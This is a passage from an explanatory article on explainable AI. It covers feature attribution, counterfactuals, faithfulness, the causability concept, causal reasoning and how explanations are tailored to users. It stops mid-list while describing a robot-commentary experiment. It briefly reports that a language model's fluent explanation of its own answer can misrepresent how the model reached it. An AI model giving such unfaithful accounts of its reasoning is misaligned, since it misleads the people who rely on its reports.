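# Explaining AI decisions to users: causability and the tailoring of explanations

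## Kinds of explanation an AI system can give

Explainable artificial intelligence is the branch of computer science that studies how to show people why an AI system produced a given output. The output is usually a prediction or decision that matters to someone, such as a loan refusal or the grading of an X-ray. An explanation may be a list of weighted factors, a heat map over a picture or a plain sentence. It can also be technically correct without helping its reader understand the decision. For that reason, *Causability and explainability of artificial intelligence in medicine* (Holzinger, Langs et al., 2019) distinguishes explainability from causability. Explainability is a system's ability to show which parts of its input or model contributed to a decision, while causability is the extent to which an explanation gives a person causal understanding.

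The need for explanations grew when trained models replaced hand-written rules. MYCIN, a 1970s expert system that identified the bacteria behind severe infections, applied rules that people had written and could print the inference steps behind each answer, so someone who doubted a rule could read it and dispute it. A trained model has no such rules to read. An algorithm adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until the outputs fit a large set of past cases, and a single weight rarely means anything by itself. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from three facts about each student. Even that network had 941 weights, and a student could see all of them and still not know why the prediction was low.

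### A heart-risk score

A small invented example makes the kinds of explanation easier to tell apart. Suppose a clinic uses the following score and flags anyone who reaches 5 points.

| Risk factor | Points | A 50-year-old patient |
|---|---|---|
| Smoker | 3 | 3 |
| High blood pressure | 2 | 2 |
| High cholesterol | 1 | 1 |
| Age over 60 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | | 6 |

The column of points and the threshold together are a global explanation, which describes how the score treats everybody. The clinic could put the same policy into words by saying that it flags smokers with high blood pressure, smokers over 60, and non-smokers over 60 who have both high blood pressure and high cholesterol. A local explanation explains one decision, such as this patient's 6 points. The two can differ even here, since age is worth 2 points in general but adds nothing to this patient's total.

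The score is also readable by design, so the model serves as its own explanation. Rudin (2018) notes in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that physicians have developed hundreds of such scoring systems, and that algorithms can now learn them from data. She argues that people should use such models for high-stakes decisions wherever they can. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but a learned list of three if-then rules about age, sex and past offences was about as accurate on data from Broward County, Florida.

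Others, including Holzinger and colleagues, see an inherent tension between accuracy and explainability, with the best-performing methods often the least transparent. The disagreement is partly about the data. Rudin's claim is strongest for tables of meaningful facts, like the clinic's, and she grants that interpretability is much harder to define for images. An organisation that already runs a model nobody can read has to add an explanation afterwards (a "post-hoc" explanation), using a second procedure that probes the finished model. Most of the methods below work that way.

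### Feature attribution

A feature attribution shows how much each input contributed to the output. For the clinic's patient, the contributions are 3 for smoking, 2 for blood pressure and 1 for cholesterol, and anyone can read them off the table. For a neural network, the contributions must be estimated, and LIME and SHAP have become standard methods for doing so.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). The program makes many copies of the case being explained, removes some features from each, and runs the model on every copy. It then fits a weighted sum with only a few terms to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The weights of those terms are the explanation. In the paper's example, a model predicts flu, and the doctor sees that sneezing and headache counted for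 the prediction while the absence of fatigue counted against it. The sum only has to approximate the model for cases close to this patient's, so it may be wrong about others. To test whether these explanations help people recognize a bad model, the researchers trained a classifier on pictures in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to detect snow. Of 27 graduate students with training in machine learning, 10 trusted the classifier before seeing the explanations and 3 trusted it afterwards.

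SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed, borrows a formula from game theory for dividing a joint payout among players: the Shapley value. Here the features are the players. The calculation starts from the average prediction, the best guess about a patient of whom nothing is known, and reveals the features one at a time, recording how far each moves the prediction. Because the order can matter, it averages over all possible orders. The shares then add up exactly to the gap between this patient's prediction and the average. For a simple points score with independent features the result reduces to

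share = points × (patient's value − average value),

where the value is 1 if the patient has the risk factor and 0 if not.

So the shares 3, 2 and 1 are correct only by comparison with someone who has no risk factors. The shares differ if the patient is compared with the clinic's average. If 20% of the clinic's patients smoke, 40% have high blood pressure, 50% have high cholesterol and 30% are over 60, the average score is 2.5. The shares are then 2.4 for smoking, 1.2 for blood pressure, 0.5 for cholesterol and −0.6 for age, because being under 60 now counts in the patient's favour. They sum to 3.5, the distance from 2.5 to 6. The shares change again if the clinic wants to explain the flag rather than the score. If this patient's three risk factors are added in any order to a person with none, the flag goes up once smoking and high blood pressure are both present, and adding high cholesterol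 never triggers it. Smoking and high blood pressure therefore get half the responsibility each, and cholesterol gets none.

Each of these attributions is right, given what it compares and measures. The central claim of Sarpong and Commey's (2026) survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, is that every attribution method makes assumptions, which should be reported with any ranking of features. In practice, different methods can give very different results. The survey cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. It also warns against reading attributions as causes. The 3 points for smoking show how the score was calculated, not how smoking affects the heart.

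For images, the usual feature attribution is a saliency map, a heat map over the picture that marks the pixels or regions with the largest attribution scores.

### Counterfactuals and rules

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to differ in the input for the decision to be different. Wachter and colleagues give the example of a bank that refuses a loan to an applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have approved it at £45,000. The applicant can use this explanation without knowing how the model works. To find a counterfactual, a program keeps the model's weights fixed and searches for the nearest input that yields the wanted output. A crude measure of distance can lead to unrealistic results. In a test on a law-school network, it produced a counterfactual in which one student's grade average rose from 2.7 to 8.4.

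For the clinic's patient, two counterfactuals lift the flag by changing a single factor. If she didn't smoke, her score would be 3, and if her blood pressure were normal, it would be 4. Normal cholesterol would leave the score at 5 and the flag in place. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023) classes a statement like this last one as a semi-factual, which says "even if" rather than "if only". This semi-factual may be worth mentioning to a patient who is about to put all her effort into her diet. Mentioning only smoking would mislead her somewhat, because treating her blood pressure would also lift the flag. For this reason, Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several different counterfactuals.

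A rule states conditions that are enough to keep the decision as it is. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016) introduced Anchors, which searches for the shortest set of conditions under which the model almost always gives the same answer. For the patient, the rule is "smoker with high blood pressure", and it always holds, whatever her age or cholesterol. Rules for trained models are looser. In a restaurant-review example from *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023), the presence of four particular words gave a positive verdict with a precision of 0.97, meaning that the model's answer stayed the same in 97% of the texts that contained them. The coverage was 0.12, meaning that only about one text in eight met the conditions, so even a precise rule may not apply to most cases.

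### Examples and concepts

A system can explain a decision by pointing to an example, as people often do. The clinic's system might show the doctor earlier patients with a similar profile whom it also flagged. Poché and colleagues distinguish similar cases from prototypes, which are typical members of a class, and from influential instances, which are the training cases that most influenced the model. Examples are easy to understand, but the viewer has to guess what makes them similar. If two objects are both red and round, a person may think the model grouped them by colour when it really used shape.

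Another advantage of the heart-risk score is that its inputs are already concepts doctors use. An image classifier works on pixel values, which people don't think in. Concept-based explanations try to explain such a model in terms of concepts people do use. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to do this after the model has been trained. For example, an analyst collects pictures of striped things and some random pictures, and finds the direction in the network's internal activity that separates the two sets. The method then measures the share of zebra pictures for which a small push in the "striped" direction raises the "zebra" score. The resulting explanation is global, meaning that it covers the whole class of zebras.

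Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, build the concepts into the model from the start. Their model for knee X-rays first estimates ten clinical features, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and then computes the severity of arthritis from those ten alone. If the model mistakes an artefact for a bone spur, a radiologist can correct that value and get a new grade. On the X-rays, the model was no less accurate than an ordinary network. On a task of naming bird species, the best version had an error rate of 19.9%, against 17.5% for an ordinary network. For both tasks, people first had to label the training images with the concepts.

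### Faithfulness

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. An explanation can have one without the other. For example, the full list of 941 weights is a perfectly faithful account of the law-school network, but the student cannot understand it.

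An explanation can also be clear but false, which is harder to notice. Many post-hoc methods build a second model that imitates the first one's outputs but may rely on different inputs. Rudin describes a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data, so an imitation could reproduce most of the predictions from race and yield the false explanation that the model predicts a man's rearrest because he is black. The clinic could make the same mistake if it noticed that most flagged patients are overweight and told them they were flagged because of their weight, when the score does not use weight.

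Users' responses cannot establish whether an explanation reflects how a system reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with it, because sensible-looking highlights would go with correct answers, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. The risk of being misled is greater when the explanation is fluent prose. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, notes that a language model's explanation of its own answer can be readable and persuasive while misrepresenting how the model reached it. Sun therefore treats usefulness to the reader as an additional quality that must be tested separately.

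Researchers disagree about how faithful an explanation must be. Any explanation simpler than the model must leave something out, so Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness and establish when a method is faithful enough for a given use. Rudin is stricter about high-stakes decisions, arguing that if explanations are wrong in a tenth of cases and nobody knows which tenth, people cannot trust any of them.

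This difficulty does not arise for the clinic's patient. The shares 3, 2 and 1, the two changes that would lift the flag, the rule about smokers with high blood pressure and the full table of points are all faithful, so faithfulness gives no reason to prefer one to another. Knowing whether someone is the patient, the doctor or the engineer who maintains the score may not settle which explanation they need. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) describes engineers who give decision-makers a ranked list of influential variables and believe they have been transparent. The decision-makers wanted to know what a feasible intervention would change and whether they could rely on the data. By that account, the doctor may need the counterfactual, the two changes that would lift the flag, as much as the patient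 does. A patient who thinks the clinic has recorded her blood pressure wrongly may have more use for the table of points.

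## Causability: whether an explanation leads a person to understand

The clinic's explanations of its heart-risk score are all accurate, so finding out which is better means looking at the people who receive them. Holzinger and colleagues proposed causability for this purpose. They define it as the extent to which an explanation of a statement brings a human expert to "a specified level of causal understanding" effectively, efficiently and satisfyingly in a particular context of use. A statement here is any output that somebody might want explained, such as a diagnosis or a risk score.

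The definition of causability takes its form from usability research. The international standard ISO 9241-11 defines usability as the extent to which particular users can reach particular goals with a product effectively, efficiently and with satisfaction, in a particular context. Holzinger and colleagues replace the product with an explanation and the goal with causal understanding. Rating an explanation therefore requires knowing who wants to understand what, just as rating the usability of a ticket machine requires knowing who wants to buy what.

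Suppose the specified level of understanding is that a clinic's patient knows that either giving up smoking or having normal blood pressure would remove her flag, and that lower cholesterol would not. The explanation is effective if she can say this afterwards, efficient if it takes her two minutes instead of twenty, and satisfying if she finds it good enough to act on. The context might be a ten-minute appointment, and the same printed explanation may work less well if it is sent by post. Holzinger and colleagues instead describe effectiveness as an adequate level of detail. That seems too weak, since a patient can misunderstand a suitably detailed explanation.

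### From experts to users

The 2019 definition covers only experts. Holzinger and colleagues distinguish the explanations that physicians give each other in medical reports from those that teachers give students and those that scientists derive from laws, and they limit themselves to the first kind. *Measuring the Quality of Explanations* (Holzinger, Carrington and Müller, 2020) restated the definition with "user" in place of "human expert". The paper mainly introduces a questionnaire, the System Causability Scale, and gives no reason for the new word.

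Changing "human expert" to "user" makes the definition much more demanding. Pathologists share a training, so they can leave much unsaid when explaining a diagnosis to each other. But users include patients, and an explanation that works for a pathologist may have almost no causability for a patient. Under the new wording, the patient's lack of vocabulary does not excuse the explanation. A user without the background has to learn something before the explanation can work, which brings back the teaching that the 2019 paper had set aside. A rating also means little without a description of the users who gave it. The thesis *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) still quotes the definition with "human expert".

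The 2020 paper also has a notation for what people bring with them:

s = f(r, k, c)

A statement s depends on representations r of some unknown fact, on prior knowledge k and on context c. For a radiologist, r might be an X-ray, k is everything she has learned (including what she could not put into words) and c is the place where she makes the decision. For a machine, k is the knowledge embedded in the algorithm and c is its technical environment. Two radiologists can draw different conclusions from the same X-ray because their prior knowledge differs.

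Strictly, the formula describes how someone reaches a statement. It can also be applied to a person who receives an explanation of that statement, because she reaches a conclusion too, and the explanation is part of her r. If the clinic writes "systolic pressure: 2 points", a nurse who knows the threshold can work out that treatment would remove the flag, but a patient who knows neither the threshold nor the word "systolic" can conclude nothing. Without using the formula, Holzinger (2021) writes in *Explainable AI and Multi-Modal Causability in Medicine* that whether a person has understood an explanation depends partly on prior knowledge and expectations.

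The framework also requires explanations to be true. In the 2020 paper, human and machine each have a model of the same facts (the "ground truth"), and an explanation must agree with both the statement and the model behind it. Without this condition, the clinic could falsely tell patients that it had flagged them for their weight, and the explanation might still do well because it was quick, clear and satisfying.

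### Whose property it is

The abstract of the 2019 paper calls causability "a property of a person" and explainability a property of a system, but the definition of causability does not support this. If causability were a property of a person, as eyesight is, the patient would have high or low causability, and the clinic could not use the term to compare two explanations it had given her. Elsewhere in the paper, Holzinger and colleagues propose causability as a measure of the interface that presents an explanation.

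Causability makes most sense as a relation between an explanation, a person, what that person wants to understand, and the setting. The abstract may only mean that researchers must measure causability in people, which is true. Taken literally, though, it implies that a bad explanation is the patient's failing.

### A pathologist explains a diagnosis

To show what human explanation looks like, Holzinger and colleagues asked an experienced pathologist about a liver biopsy. The pathologist diagnosed steatohepatitis, a fatty and inflamed liver, with mild scarring. The pathologist added that the tissue matched the alcoholic form of the disease and asked whether the patient had a history of alcohol abuse.

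When asked what had been relevant, the pathologist listed about a dozen observations. Some were signs of disease, such as fat in an estimated 30% of the tissue, or swollen liver cells with white blood cells around them. Others were normal findings, such as the preserved structure of the lobules, the small units of the liver.

Holzinger and colleagues also asked for the general procedure. The pathologist begins with what the naked eye can see, such as the number of samples and the quality of the staining, then moves to low and then higher magnification. At each stage, the pathologist checks a set of features, each with its own possible values. For example, the lobules may be preserved, disturbed or destroyed, and scarring alone has about ten forms. They add that even this long list falls far short of a textbook.

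Neither account explains how the observations support the diagnosis. According to Holzinger and colleagues, each feature contributes with its own weight and causal relations, which belong to a model the expert has acquired through training and experience. A colleague with a similar model can fill in the links, but the patient cannot, so the dozen observations would be about as useful to her as a list of a neural network's weights.

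The case also makes the difference between human and machine explanations look smaller. Holzinger and colleagues argue that an explanation of a human statement always refers to a human model, so its causability is always measurable, but they also admit that experts sometimes cannot explain their decisions. The pathologist could not see the cause of the disease on the slide; the tissue suggested alcohol, but the pathologist had to ask. The case involves only one pathologist and one biopsy, and the researchers did not test whether anyone understood the diagnosis better after reading either account.

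### Three levels of causal question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about causes into three levels. Holzinger and colleagues want causability measured at each level, and they give a medical question for each.

| Level | Activity | Medical question |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Seeing | What does a feature on the slide tell the pathologist about the disease? |
| Intervention | Doing | If the doctor recommends this treatment, will the patient be cured? |
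| Counterfactual | Looking back | Was it the treatment that cured the patient? |

An invented example shows why an answer at one level does not answer the question at the next. Of 200 patients with high blood pressure, 100 have severe cases and 100 have mild ones. Doctors have treated 80 of the severe cases and 20 of the mild ones. The table gives the share of each group who later have a heart attack.

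| | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 20% of 80 | 30% of 20 |
| Mild | 5% of 20 | 10% of 80 |
| All | 17% of 100 | 14% of 100 |

At the level of association, treated patients are worse off, with 17 heart attacks compared with 14 among untreated patients. In Pearl's notation, these are values of P(y | x), the probability of y among people for whom we see x. Intervention, written P(y | do(x)), concerns what would happen if doctors treated everyone. If severity is the only relevant difference between the groups, treating everyone would result in 20 heart attacks among the severe cases and 5 among the mild, or 12.5% of all patients. Treating no one would result in 30 and 10, or 20%. Treatment helps, and it looked harmful only because doctors gave it mostly to severe cases.

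Suppose an untreated severe patient has had a heart attack, and we want to know whether treatment would have prevented it. Of 100 severe patients, 30 have an attack without treatment and 20 have one with it. If treatment never triggers an attack, it would have prevented 10 of the 30 attacks, so the probability is one in three. But the totals would be the same if treatment prevented all 30 and triggered 20 in other patients. Even a perfect trial could therefore only show that the probability is between one third and one.

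### Causes of a prediction and causes of a disease

A trained model usually learns from records like the ones in the last table, and it learns associations, so it is unclear what a causal understanding of its output would be. The definition does not specify whether this means understanding what caused the prediction or what caused the disease.

The clinic's score has causes in the first sense. If a nurse changes "smoker" to "non-smoker" on the form, the total falls from 6 to 3. The result of this intervention on the score is certain, but it isn't evidence about the patient's heart. Feature attributions can mislead people even about the score. Sarpong and Commey report that researchers have published papers that misinterpret an attribution as the amount the prediction would change if the feature rose by one unit. In this patient's score, smoking has an attribution of 2.4 points relative to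 the clinic's average patient, but changing her to a non-smoker lowers the score by 3.

The confusion is more dangerous when it concerns the disease. *Causality in Explainable AI*, from CHAI, a research hub on causality in healthcare AI, describes a system that flags a patient for sepsis, with low blood pressure as the leading factor. The explanation shows only that the model used the blood pressure reading, but a doctor will naturally infer that sepsis made the pressure drop, which may or may not be true. In another of CHAI's examples, a classifier correctly identified a brain tumour by relying on the patient's eyeball.

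*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods* (2020) explains why this happens so easily. A predictive model uses whatever is associated with the outcome, so its inputs may be causes of the disease, effects of it, or other causes of those effects. *Systematic examination of the PREVENT equations for cardiovascular disease risk* reports a real example, in which people who take blood-pressure drugs get a higher predicted risk than untreated people with the same blood pressure. The drugs are a sign of a longer or more severe history, as in the invented table. "Your medication raised your risk score" would be faithful to the model, but a patient who stopped taking her tablets because of it would have badly misunderstood it.

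*Making predictions under interventions*, a study of primary-care patients in New Zealand, measured the size of such errors by reading an existing risk model as if it were causal. On that reading, blood-pressure medication multiplies the risk of cardiovascular disease by 1.12 (95% interval 0.85 to 1.40), whereas outside evidence puts the figure at 0.73, a clear benefit. For giving up smoking, the model's figure of 0.63 was much closer to the outside figure, also 0.73. A causal reading is therefore sometimes roughly right, but users can't tell when from the model alone. *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (2024) works out conditions under which changing a model's input reveals a real effect, and warns that these conditions can fail when something relevant is missing from the data.

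A feeling of causal understanding is also a poor guide to actual understanding. In the 2020 paper, a physician used the new questionnaire to rate the Framingham heart-risk tool and gave it the top mark for helping to understand causality. One of the tool's inputs is HDL, the "good" cholesterol, but whether HDL protects the heart is disputed. *CANHEART* cites a gene variant that raises HDL without lowering the risk of heart attack, and large trials in which HDL-raising drugs failed to help patients. But Burgess, Freitag and colleagues (2014), in *Using Multivariable Mendelian Randomization to Disentangle the Causal Effects of Lipid Fractions*, analysed 185 genetic variants and concluded that HDL may be protective.

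Which causes matter depends on what the person wants to do. A patient checking the clinic's record needs to know only the causes of the score, but a patient choosing a treatment needs to know the causes of heart disease, which no explanation of the score can provide. Holzinger and colleagues recognize this difficulty and write that measuring the causability of an explanation of a machine's statement requires either a causal model, which most learning algorithms lack, or a mapping between the machine's model and the human one.

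*Explainability and causability in digital pathology* (Plass, Kargl and colleagues, 2023), a review co-written by Holzinger, describes a case where such a mapping looks feasible. Pathologists estimate how fast a tumour is growing from the percentage of its cell nuclei that stain for the protein Ki-67. A program can mark each nucleus it counts as positive or negative and calculate the percentage, and the pathologist can click on wrong marks to correct them. Earlier studies have established what the percentage means for the patient, so the program only has to show that it counted the right things.

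### Whether explanations need a causal theory

Some writers outside Graz, where Holzinger's group coined the term "causability", adopted it with little change. *Human, All Too Human?*, a 2021 appraisal of AI in medical imaging, repeats the comparison with usability almost word for word. Other writers wanted to define the causal part more strictly.

*Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Chou, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reviews algorithms that generate counterfactual explanations for any model. Its summary table marks one of the 25 algorithms as causal. The others search for a nearby input without representing how one feature affects another in the world. Chou and colleagues conclude that such methods rest on spurious correlations and "cannot promote causability". The exception, Recourse, treats each recommended action as an intervention in a causal model,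 and its developers had to allow for the causal model usually being incomplete.

Blood-pressure drugs illustrate a concern about explanations that change one input and leave the rest alone, such as "If your blood pressure were normal, your risk would be lower." The patient might lower her blood pressure by taking tablets, but a score like PREVENT would then add to her estimated risk because she takes them. A search for the smallest change that lowers her score might even propose that she stop taking them.

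The argument is weaker where the model makes the decision. When a bank refuses a loan because its model gave a low score, the model is a cause of the refusal. "We would have approved it at £45,000" is then a true causal claim about the bank, and it requires no theory of the economy. Explaining how the applicant could reach £45,000 does require such a theory, because a second job might change other things the bank considers. Similarly, a counterfactual can help a patient understand what caused the clinic's flag without explaining anything about her heart. The claim that counterfactuals "cannot promote causability" is therefore too sweeping.

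Chou and colleagues think causability involves more than formal theory. They also want systems to adapt explanations to different users and to answer questions, such as how a patient's fever would change the explanation. They found only one framework built on causability, by Shin, who used it to study trust. They object that it focused on how people interact with the system and lacked a formal theory of causality. Carloni, Berti and Colantonio (2023), in *The role of causality in explainable artificial intelligence*, distinguish causability from causality and review causality.

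Karimi (2026) makes the most ambitious version of the demand in *Position*. He argues that every question people ask of explainable AI is about causes, whether it concerns the world ("Why are most successful applicants male?"), the workings of the model or a single decision. Under his two theorems, anyone with the true causal model can answer all these questions correctly, and anyone with a wrong causal model will answer at least one incorrectly.

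The theorems prove less than they seem to, because the second follows almost immediately from a definition and an assumption. Karimi defines a correct answer as one that matches the true causal model, and he assumes that any two different models disagree on at least one of his questions. He defends the true model as an ideal that researchers can approach without reaching it, and he accepts that correlations may be enough for someone who only wants to detect patterns or bias. In his view, how much causal grounding an explanation needs depends on what the person is trying to do.

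Karimi also raises an objection to his own position, and it may be the most important one for causability. People often reason about objects and forces, or ask what would have happened if a reasonable person had acted differently, and this reasoning is hard to write as equations between variables. He grants that even a perfect causal model of an image's pixels would be unhelpful until someone translated it into concepts people use, so a causal account can be true without a person understanding it.

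### When causal information helps

Giving people correct causal information can make their decisions worse. Zheng, Marsh and colleagues (2020) tested its effect in *How causal information affects decisions*, using everyday decisions and no AI system. In their first experiment, 1,718 people advised a new student who wanted to avoid putting on weight. The options were a half-hour walk every weekend, a healthy diet, avoiding friends and watching less television. The researchers counted the diet as correct because it was the most direct cause. Of the participants given no causal information, 88.8% chose the diet, compared with 82.7% of those who saw a short text about what affects body weight and 80.1% of those who saw a diagram of it.

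The researchers suspected that people already had ideas about weight and that the diagram got in the way. So the second experiment used a less familiar subject, managing type 2 diabetes, and compared participants with and without the disease.

| Question and participants | Correct without causal information | Correct with a causal diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Weight, all participants | 88.8% | 80.1% |
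| Diabetes, people without the disease | 69.9% | 86.6% |
| Diabetes, people with type 2 | 61.5% | 50.0% |

Chou and colleagues cite this work as showing that causal information helps people only if they have no prior knowledge or beliefs about a task. This describes the researchers' hypothesis fairly but their data only loosely. Zheng and colleagues recorded whether people had diabetes, not what they believed about it. The drop in the last row of the table, from 8 correct answers among 13 people to 5 among 10, could easily be chance. The gain among people without diabetes was much more reliable, and a third experiment repeated it, with a rise from 66.9% to 86.6%. The share who felt very confident also rose, from 41.7% to 68.8%. On the weight question, however, the diagram lowered confidence from 82.6% to 69.5%.

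In a fourth experiment, causal information lowered accuracy on a question about retirement savings from 70.3% to 58.0%, whether or not people had experience of such decisions. On a new diabetes question, it no longer helped people without the disease. The same participants got about 80% of questions right when the causal information was about invented subjects, such as switches that control a conveyor belt. The evidence that causal information harms decisions about familiar subjects is therefore stronger than the evidence that it helps newcomers, and an inability to read causal diagrams is unlikely to explain the harm.

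Kleinberg, Leone and colleagues (2025), in *Causal information changes how we reason*, studied why causal information can make decisions less accurate. They asked 337 people four questions about health and money and had them write down how they had decided. Accuracy again fell, from 61.6% without causal information to 53.5% with a text and 50.1% with a diagram. People did not simply apply what they had read. One participant reasoned that spreading savings over many products must be riskier because it would be harder to keep track of them all. Among people given a diagram, those who relied only on the information provided did better. Among people given a text, those whose beliefs partly matched it tended to do worse, and those whose beliefs did not match it at all tended to do better. Kleinberg and colleagues, who describe the study as exploratory, suggest that the difficulty lies in reconciling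 new information with existing beliefs.

These studies gave people general guidance, and explanations of a model's output may work differently. But they suggest that a designer can't ensure causability just by getting the causes right. A correct diagram about blood pressure might help a patient who has just had her first high reading and confuse one who has managed the condition for ten years. Kleinberg and colleagues also cite earlier work in which people made better decisions when they saw only the causal paths relevant to their choice, and worse decisions when they saw more.

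## Finding out who needs the explanation and what for

The same explanation can help one person and confuse another, so a designer first has to learn the recipient's role, purpose, available time, knowledge of the subject and knowledge of AI. Purpose needs the most care, because a job title doesn't reveal it. At the clinic with the heart-risk score, the same doctor may want to act on a flag, contest one or learn which patients the score tends to miss. An inspector who audits the score and an engineer who repairs it look at many patients at once, and may have no interest in any particular patient.

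### Interviews and lists of questions

Researchers usually find out who needs an explanation, and what for, through interviews. For *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) interviewed 20 designers and other user-experience staff at IBM, most of whom worked on software for analysis and decision support. These staff work out what users need and agree with engineers on what is feasible.

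These designers gave mostly practical reasons for wanting explanations, rather than curiosity about algorithms. A supply-chain manager who sees that a delivery will be late needs to know why, because a phone call may fix a small hold-up but not a delay caused by a storm. People who write clinic notes wanted to know how a program extracted information from the notes, so that they could adapt the way they wrote. Different purposes favour different explanations. Natural-resource analysts already reason by analogy, and their designer thought similar past cases would help them most. A designer of clinical decision software doubted that doctors wanted the system's rationale at all, arguing that they know how to choose a treatment and need help with everything around the decision.

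To structure the interviews, Liao and colleagues sorted existing explanation methods by the question each could answer and added questions about the data, the output and the system's performance. This gave nine kinds of question. The table illustrates them with invented examples about the clinic's score.

| Kind of question | Example at the clinic | What can answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Whose records did the developers use to set the points? | A description of the data |
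| Output | What does a flag mean, and what should I do about it? | A description of the output |
| Performance | How often does the score flag the wrong people? | Error rates |
| How | How does the score treat patients in general? | The table of points, or another global explanation |
| Why | Why did it flag this patient? | A feature attribution or a rule |
| Why not | Why didn't it flag her brother, who also smokes? | A counterfactual |
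| What if | What would her score be if she were over 60? | A new calculation with that change |
| How to be that | What would lift the flag? | A counterfactual |
| How to still be this | What could change without lifting the flag? | A rule |

Two questions that sound alike can need different answers. Suppose the patient's brother smokes and has high cholesterol but normal blood pressure, which gives him 4 points and no flag. If she asks why the score flagged her, a feature attribution puts smoking first, with 3 points. If she means "why me and not him?", the answer is her blood pressure, and smoking is irrelevant because they both smoke.

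The designers first listed from memory the questions users asked them, and then went through cards showing the nine kinds of question. This order was sensible because a list based on what algorithms can answer may leave out what people want to know. The interviews produced 170 user questions, of which 124 fitted the nine kinds. Another 22 were too specific to one product, and the remaining 24 led to five new forms of question. Even within the nine kinds, users wanted to know things the original list had missed, such as how many cases the developers had trained the model on and which groups of people were missing from the data.

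Users' needs also change over time. People tend to ask about data and output when they start using a system, and one designer said that their questions become much more specific once they trust it. Time pressure also matters. The designer of a medical imaging system reported that doctors cared most about working without interruption, and that every additional explanation made this harder.

All this evidence about users is second-hand, from designers at a single company, and it can't include needs that none of them had noticed. Still, a list of questions gives designers and engineers something concrete to discuss. In *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021) built a design process around such a list. The users' questions determine the choice of method, the design and the evaluation. They demonstrated the process on a system that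 predicts adverse events in healthcare.

Surveys can reach more people than interviews. Lim and Dey, whose work Liao and colleagues drew on, gave crowd workers scenarios involving applications that react to their user's surroundings and collected the questions the workers asked. But people who only imagine a system may ask for more than they would use. Ain, Chatti and colleagues (2026), in *Visual or Textual*, studied CourseMapper, which recommends videos and Wikipedia articles on concepts a student has marked as not understood. Most users of an earlier system had found explanations of how its algorithm worked too technical or unnecessary, so the designers left these out of CourseMapper. Even so, 36 of the 54 people who tried CourseMapper said they didn't need its detailed explanation of why it had recommended a video. Choosing a video has minor consequences, however, and an applicant who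 wants to challenge a bank's refusal of a loan might read a detailed explanation in full.

### Two users of a comment filter

A finished profile can be short. The example below uses a filter from an experiment in *User Characteristics in Explainable AI* (Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues, 2024). The filter labels internet comments as toxic or non-toxic for a person to check. One comment complains that people may no longer use "bastard", which was "a perfectly good word for centuries". LIME gave "bastard" a weight of 0.83 towards the toxic label, and no other word had a weight above 0.03. The two users in the example are invented.

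| | Moderator | Writer of the comment |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Decides whether flagged comments stay up | Wrote a comment that the filter flagged |
| Knowledge of the subject | Knows the site's rules and many past cases | Knows what the comment meant, but perhaps not the rules |
| Knowledge of AI | Knows from experience that the filter makes mistakes | Possibly none |
| Purpose | To act: keep or remove the comment | To contest the flag |
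| Time | A few seconds | Several minutes, once |
| Main question | Why did the filter flag this? | Why is this against the rules, and what could I have written instead? |
| Explanation | The comment with "bastard" highlighted | The word, the rule it may have broken, a wording that the filter accepts and a way to appeal |

The highlighted word is enough for the moderator, who can see that the writer was discussing an insult and hadn't aimed it at anyone. The writer can probably guess which word caused the trouble, but not whether the site forbids even mentioning it, and no analysis of the filter will answer that. If the moderator passes several such comments to the engineer who maintains the filter, the engineer will want to know how often it flags insults that people are only quoting. The profile is a set of reasonable guesses until someone tries these explanations on real moderators and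 writers.

### Knowledge of the subject and of AI

A profile could also record details such as age, schooling and personality. Collecting each fact takes effort and intrudes on the person, so a fact is worth collecting only if it would change the explanation they receive.

Users' knowledge of the subject seems an obvious basis for tailoring explanations. According to Ain and colleagues' summary of a 2021 experiment on user expertise by Szymanski, Millecamp and Verbert, people preferred visual explanations, but lay users performed better with text. A designer who only asked lay users which version they liked might therefore have chosen the one that helped them less.

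Satisfaction is hard to interpret for a similar reason. In *Explaining AI Without Code*, Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026) showed ten machine learning novices and ten experts the same three kinds of explanation, including SHAP values. The novices rated the explanations more favourably, while the experts were more critical of their completeness and detail. With so few people, the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.082). Even if it is real, the novices may have been more satisfied only because they didn't know what was missing.

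Knowing about AI can also mislead people. Ehsan and Riedl (2020), in *Human-centered Explainable AI*, suggested giving the same explanation to engineers and to lay riders of self-driving cars and comparing how they responded. Researchers later ran an experiment of this kind with robots in place of cars. They recruited 96 students from an AI course at an American university and 53 crowd workers with no knowledge of programming or AI. Everyone watched videos of three robots crossing a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to fetch food. The robots made identical moves and differed only in their commentary:

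- a robot that gave reasons in plain English, such as having to wait for a gap between the boulders
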